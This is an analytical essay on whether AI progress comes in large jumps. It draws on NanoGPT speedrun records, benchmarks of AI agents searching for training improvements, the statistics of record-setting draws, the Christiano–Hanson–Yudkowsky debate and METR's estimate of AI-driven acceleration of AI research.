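Combining all 92 steps gives a very different result. The nine largest supply 69% of the total logarithmic gain, and the last step alone supplies 30%. The Hill estimator, applied to the ten largest steps, gives an α of about 1.0, which indicates a very heavy tail even though the sizes are already logarithms. But this sample mixes the easy gains of 2024, the long run of small adjustments and two unusual entries at the end. Steps drawn from several thin-tailed distributions with different averages can produce a similar estimate, so it doesn't show that any single search had a heavy tail.

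### Where did the ideas come from?

In April 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, classified the first 77 records with the help of an AI model. Together, those records made training 31 times as fast.

| Origin of the idea | Speed-up | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7x | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0x | 32% |
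| Invented in the contest | 1.6x | 14% |

The first 20 records came mostly from importing or adapting techniques that other researchers had already published but the starting code lacked. One contestant cut training time by 30% by switching to a newly released library for the model's attention mechanism. This pattern resembles a finite pool in which searchers find the large discoveries first. Contestants knew roughly from published results which techniques would help most, and they used those up within months.

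Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the records after that. That invention was Muon, an optimizer that cut the training time by 21%. The roughly 19 later inventions together gave a speed-up of only about 1.27x, so the average one helped no more than an ordinary adjustment. Muon has since been used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which makes it far more important than a 21% cut in a small contest would suggest.

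Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. These four cut training time by 1.2%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 1.3%, about as much as other records of the period. METR rates none of the four ideas as deep, but finds them similar to recent human entries. One of the agents found that a setting in the code had had no effect for months. Wang (2026) reported in June that an entry made by an AI had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or 3%.

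### From 39.9 seconds to 6.7

In record 93, Brunborg's program goes through 37 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and builds a table of which tokens follow each short sequence. When the model predicts the next token, it receives the most common continuations as hints, and it learns how much weight to give them.

The hints greatly reduce the loss on passages that recur only occasionally. The test text includes parts of *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in the stored text. On passages like these, the loss is 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 for the new model. Most of the overall gain, however, comes from more mundane text, such as advertisements and birthday wishes.

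Brunborg calls the 6.7 seconds a world record, but it is unclear whether the contest's organizers have accepted it. The rules as of October 2025 could be read as allowing or excluding it. They define the goal as a probability model that assigns a high enough probability to the test text, and a network with a table is such a model. But they also forbid changes to the training text, and the table covers about 50 times as much text as the record-holding model at that time was trained on. In January 2025 the organizers had classed a 2.77-minute run, which would have beaten the record at the time by 7%, as outside the rules because it divided the text into different tokens.

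For a contestant, looking up text is one more draw, and a very good one, but it is a different kind of draw for anyone who wants to know how much more efficiently a network can learn. Most earlier entries helped the network learn faster from the same text, whereas the table reduces how much it has to learn. Anyone who uses the finished model also has to store the table, and training time doesn't reflect that extra storage. The gain may shrink for large models, because they train on far more text, which already includes many of the stored passages. It may not disappear, though, since models retain little of the text that appears only once or twice in their training data.

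The idea built on earlier records. Record 62 gave the model a table of learned values for pairs of neighbouring tokens. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, attributes 5.1 of the 5.6 seconds saved to that table and the rest to a bug fix. Record 92 included a much larger table, with 84.6 million rows, among at least six changes. If the six contributed equally, each cut the time by about 8%, as much as the best of the previous 70 records. So three of the four largest steps since May 2025 involved lookup tables, and each of the three was larger than the one before. As with matrix multiplication, the steps within the old approach did not indicate how much a new approach could add.

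### The same search by 18 models

The contest also has a track in which entrants may change only the optimizer and a few related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described how two AI agents searched for improvements for two weeks. They ran about 10,000 experiments and got down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

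The company, which trains AI models, found that the agents were good at tuning and combining methods but depended on new human entries for ideas. When it required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a larger comparison from later in 2026, with 153 runs by 18 models. By then the human record was 2,600 steps, down from a baseline of 3,290. The table shows five of the models.

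| Model | Experiments | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 811 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 292 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 213 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 27% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 489 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 | 8% |

The number of experiments explains little of the difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more experiments than Fable 5 but closed less than half as much of the gap, and Opus 5 did far better than Muse Spark 1.1 with fewer experiments. Better models seem to draw from a better distribution, or to build more effectively on what they have already found.

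Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead of Opus 5, partly because it ran longer. After 24 hours it led by only 35 steps. No model reached the human record, which had fallen by 13% since May.

Variation between runs of the same model is harder to judge. The comparison ranks each model by its best run, out of more than eight on average, so luck improves every result. Only Kimi K3 appears twice, with two different programs for running its commands, and its results were 2,930 and 2,974 steps. That 44-step difference is larger than the 10-step difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3's better result, so the order of models with similar results may mean little.

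### Failures, rules and scale

The speedrun's logbook omits failed attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), by a team from a Yale class, describes dozens of failed experiments before a change that saved 0.6 seconds. Other contestants may have needed far fewer attempts or far more. Contestants set 15 records in the ten weeks to the end of March 2026 and 16 in the following seven months, but without a count of failures, nobody can tell whether records slowed because good ideas were running out or because people were trying less often. The sizes of the improvements don't distinguish between these explanations either, since under an exponential tail they stay the same in both cases.

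Records also don't correspond one-to-one with ideas. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that one change in 2025, a gradually changing attention window, saved about four seconds in total over four entries. In a separate contest for a larger model, the second record cut the time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes because it brought over the improvements from the smaller model's contest all at once. Counting that record as a single draw would treat all those improvements as one 12-fold gain.

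The timing rules matter because most steps are small. After record 21, the organizers banned one software option and changed what the clock includes. These changes, together with a newer version of the software, made the same record 2.7% slower, which is more than most later records gained. The organizers later found that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, had missed the target by about 0.001, but let them stand because an unrelated change had probably caused this. These problems don't affect the largest steps, but they make the exact distribution of the smallest ones unreliable.

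Some of the gains carry over to larger models. Jordan applied the October 2024 version to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 12 times as many as in the contest, and reached GPT-2's level 2.5 times as cheaply as Karpathy had. By then, training in the contest was about 3.5 times as fast. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work on Transformers and LSTMs that analyzes the speedrun, also finds slightly larger gains in smaller models. It suggests that contestants have partly fitted their methods to this one test.

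The same analysis finds no speedrun change whose benefit clearly grows with scale, as the Transformer's does. Such a change is unlikely to appear in the contest, because contestants train with roughly 10^18 operations or fewer. At that scale, a change like B above would slow training down, so it would never set a record.

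## Would more researchers make AI progress smoother?

The number of attempts to improve AI is growing quickly because AI companies keep hiring and now use AI systems as researchers too. Whether this makes progress smoother depends on the kind of smoothness. Many people expect it to, arguing that with so many researchers, somebody will find each improvement early and no single discovery will put one developer far ahead.

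### The argument from competition

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that for most inventions, a slightly worse version is easier to make than the finished one and almost as useful. If many people are trying, somebody will make the worse version first. Investors also have a reason to pay for it. Christiano argued that if it is worth raising a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could only transform it. So competitors find a small or partial version of a large improvement before anyone achieves the whole improvement.

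Smooth progress could still be very fast. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and later estimated about a 30% chance that this was wrong.

The economist Robin Hanson came to a similar view from the history of innovation, where he argues that most of the value comes from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he gives the example of locomotives, whose best speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly. He adds that big ideas usually need many small ones before they work.

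Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued with Hanson about this since the 2000s, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, because it discarded everything people had learned about Go and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one big advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large such events tend to be, although two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

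That reply works only for someone who already expects a heavy tail, like that of earthquakes. A single huge result can be enough to reject the assumption of a thin tail. For example, the exponential distribution that fitted 70 steps of the NanoGPT speedrun gave a later step a probability of less than 1 in 10^16.

Yudkowsky also asked what could change Hanson's mind before it was too late. In 2018 Hanson proposed testing whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy by checking whether citations are spread more unequally among recent machine learning papers than among papers in other fields. He expected that they weren't. He acknowledged that citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on its size, which would make every field look the same, but he thought this unlikely.

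Citations are probably spread too evenly to show how much technical advances differ in size. Under the lognormal distribution that fits many fields, the top tenth of papers receives about 44% of the citations, while the top tenth of patents in several collections held more than 80% of the value. Machine learning could therefore pass Hanson's test and still have very large technical advances. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of a decade's measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer, which suggests that it has had such advances.

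Yudkowsky objects more broadly that small technical steps can have large effects. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies down if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones, but keeps growing if each leads to 1.001. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the impact. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas developers will try to make each AI system as useful as they can. If AI has such a threshold, extra researchers would bring the field to it sooner, but they wouldn't make crossing it more gradual.

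### A crowded field with an empty corner

Critics of Christiano's argument also point out that it depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Before the Wright brothers, a fair number of people worked on flight if balloons and airships count, but few worked on heavier-than-air machines. After any surprise, a defender can say that the successful approach was its own, uncrowded field.

Christiano answers that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one. In a field that many people care about, others notice the new approach and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, as happened with solar power and deep learning. But overtaking takes time only if the new idea needs a lot of further work, and in mathematics and software it may need very little. OpenAI's polynomial method for matrix multiplication beat the old record by a wide margin in its first published form.

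As an invented example of crowding, suppose researchers have made a million draws with approach A, which has an exponential tail with a scale of one unit. The record is then about 13.8 units. Hardly anyone has tried approach B, whose tail has a scale of two units. Each draw from B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating the record, and those that succeed exceed it by two units on average.

If A gets a hundred times as many draws, the record rises to about 18.4, and a draw from B has only one chance in 10,000 of beating it. The extra draws from A therefore delay B's first success, but they don't reduce its average size, which is still two units.

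Progress also speeds up once people switch to B. Raising the best result five units above the original record of 13.8 takes about 12,000 draws from B, but nearly 150 million from A. The first success may look modest, because the switch mostly changes how fast the record rises afterwards.

### The same records, only sooner

Christiano's argument fits a fixed pool of discoveries in which searchers tend to find the large ones first, so more searching shrinks the largest one left. If discoveries are instead i.i.d. draws from an unlimited distribution, earlier searching doesn't affect how large later ones can be.

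When a draw beats the current record r, its size follows the distribution of draws that exceed r. That distribution doesn't depend on how many researchers there are or how fast they work. If everyone worked a hundred times as fast, the same draws would produce the same records in the same order, a hundred times sooner. Adding researchers likewise makes records come sooner without changing how large they tend to be.

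If a field has made 10,000 draws and continues to a million, it will set ln 100, or about 4.6, more records on average, for any continuous distribution. How much those records raise the best result depends on the distribution's tail.

| Tail | Expected best, 10,000 draws | Expected best, 1,000,000 draws | Average next step, at 10,000 | Average next step, at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.85 | 4.86 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
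| Exponential | 9.8 | 14.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 177 | 1,772 | 177 | 1,772 |

So a hundred times as much research shrinks the next step by less than a fifth if the tail is normal, and doesn't change it if the tail is exponential. If the tail is Pareto, the next step becomes ten times as large but stays the same percentage of the record.

The number of researchers determines how long this takes. At 1,000 draws a month, going from 10,000 draws to a million takes more than 80 years, but with a hundred times as many researchers it takes ten months.

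### Three meanings of "smoother"

Smoother progress can mean that each new record beats the old one by less, that the best result jumps less in a given month, or that the leading team is less far ahead. More researchers can make progress smoother in one of these ways and rougher in another.

Suppose the draws have a normal tail, and a field that has made 10,000 of them goes from 1,000 a month to 100,000. By the time it reaches a million draws, the average step has shrunk from 0.23 to 0.19 standard deviations, and the best draw's expected lead over the second best from 0.25 to 0.20. But in the first month after the expansion, the expected best rises by 0.55, over twenty times the 0.026 it rose in the month before.

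Ten months later, the burst is over. The month's 100,000 draws are again only a tenth of the total, as 1,000 draws were before the expansion, and the expected monthly gain is back to about 0.02.

With an exponential tail, steps and leads keep the same average size throughout, and only the monthly jumps change. Raising the record by more than d units is as hard as beating e^d times as many earlier draws. After N draws, the chance that a month with n new draws achieves this is therefore

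n / (n + N·e^d).

The chance of a jump of more than two units is 1.3% in a month with 1,000 draws and 58% in a month with 100,000. Governments and competitors would get much less warning, even though no single discovery was larger.

A lead can also be measured by how long it lasts. A record has an even chance of surviving as many further draws as the field has already made. At 10,000 draws, that means ten months for the small field and about three days for the expanded one, so a team with the same lead in quality has much less time to use it in the expanded field. This effect also fades, since after a million draws at the higher rate, the typical record again lasts about ten months.

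More researchers make progress smoother when improvements add up, as many gains in training efficiency roughly do on a log scale. If improvement sizes have a finite variance, making a hundred times as many improvements shrinks the yearly total's fluctuations, relative to its average, by a factor of 10. With a tail as heavy as the one Azevedo and colleagues estimated for changes to Bing (α = 1.15), the fluctuations shrink by a factor of only about 1.8.

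Some of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky may come from whether improvements add up or only the best one counts. With α = 2, the largest of a million improvements is only about 0.1% of their total, so a field that can combine them all advances steadily. If only the best one counts, the same draws produce a long wait for a new record, which is on average twice the old one.

### When AI systems make the draws

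AI systems could increase the number of attempts far more than hiring does. The effect depends on whether they increase it once or keep increasing it.

Suppose the total number of draws has been doubling every year and the tail is Pareto, so the best result has grown at a constant percentage rate. Suppose also that, from now on, AI systems make the number of draws in each year three times what it would have been. The next table compares this with two alternatives. A pace of 1 means that the best result grows at its old rate.

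| Change in draws | Pace in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled once | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Multiplied by ten once | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Total now quadruples every year | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

After a one-off increase in the number of draws, the pace returns to normal, but the field keeps what it gained. If α = 2, tripling the draws once makes the best result 1.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been, which puts the field about 1.6 years ahead of its old path. Progress stays faster only if the number of draws keeps growing faster than before.

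METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence on what AI systems have done so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

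Outsiders can't fully check these figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One year at double the pace is also equally consistent with a one-time tripling of draws and a lasting acceleration. In the example above, these explanations differ clearly in the second year, so repeating the measurement in late 2027 would be more informative.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the help from AI must already be growing. Cotra notes that a model's overall capability depends on both methods and training compute, so if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress without faster growth in compute, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the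 two matter equally and only the work has increased, it must have increased by a factor of four to nine, the square of the speedup in methods.

That would have been enough at the start, but faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' work by about ten, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The estimate is very uncertain, and people often misjudge their own speed.

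Ten times as much work doesn't mean ten times as many draws, since a draw is an idea that somebody has tested. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

Ten times the labor alone gives 3.5 times the progress, while ten times both labor and computing power gives ten times. Tadepalli argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but computing power for experiments is separate.

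The added draws may also resemble one another, because copies of one model tend to try the same things. If the results of any two draws have a correlation of 0.5, making a hundred times as many draws raises the effective number of independent draws only about tenfold.

The number of draws could keep growing without more chips or staff if each improvement makes AI systems better at finding the next. With a Pareto tail, doubling the best result takes 2^α times as many draws in total, so progress accelerates only if each doubling makes AI systems work more than 2^α times as fast. That factor is 4 if α = 2, but 1,024 if α = 10, the lower limit that Kortum's productivity data suggested. Nobody has measured α for AI research as a whole.

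Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's findings as showing neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns so far. If so, the required factor may be low, or new methods may be improving the distribution. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, and a year is a short time to see returns diminish.

### Do leading companies have better methods?

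A surprising discovery can put one company ahead only if methods matter enough relative to the other differences between companies. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure this using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split the differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, into the effects of training compute, release date, developer and individual model.

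Among the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The share was 88% for GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part of the data. The computing power behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while methods that spread through the whole industry contributed a factor of 7.5. A rival without a similar computing budget could hardly have caught up with GPT-4.5 by hiring more researchers.

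Methods mattered much more for smaller models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others for the same score. Mertens and colleagues found that even among models from a single developer, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th, after allowing for release date. If these differences are roughly lognormal, the best of ten models from one company would typically be about nine times as efficient as its average model. Some of this variation is deliberate rather than luck, because companies train some models for special purposes.

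The analysis probably understates the value of methods at the frontier. It gives each developer a single efficiency factor at every scale, so if a developer's methods work better in larger training runs, it attributes part of their benefit to compute. It also ends before the acceleration that METR found.

If AI systems now multiply one company's draws but not its rivals', the companies could move further apart. Suppose one of five equal laboratories starts making ten times as many draws as each of the others, and eventually accounts for 71% of all draws. With an exponential tail, its chance of holding the best result rises from 20% to 71%. The expected lead of whichever laboratory is in front rises much less, from 1.1 units to 1.5.
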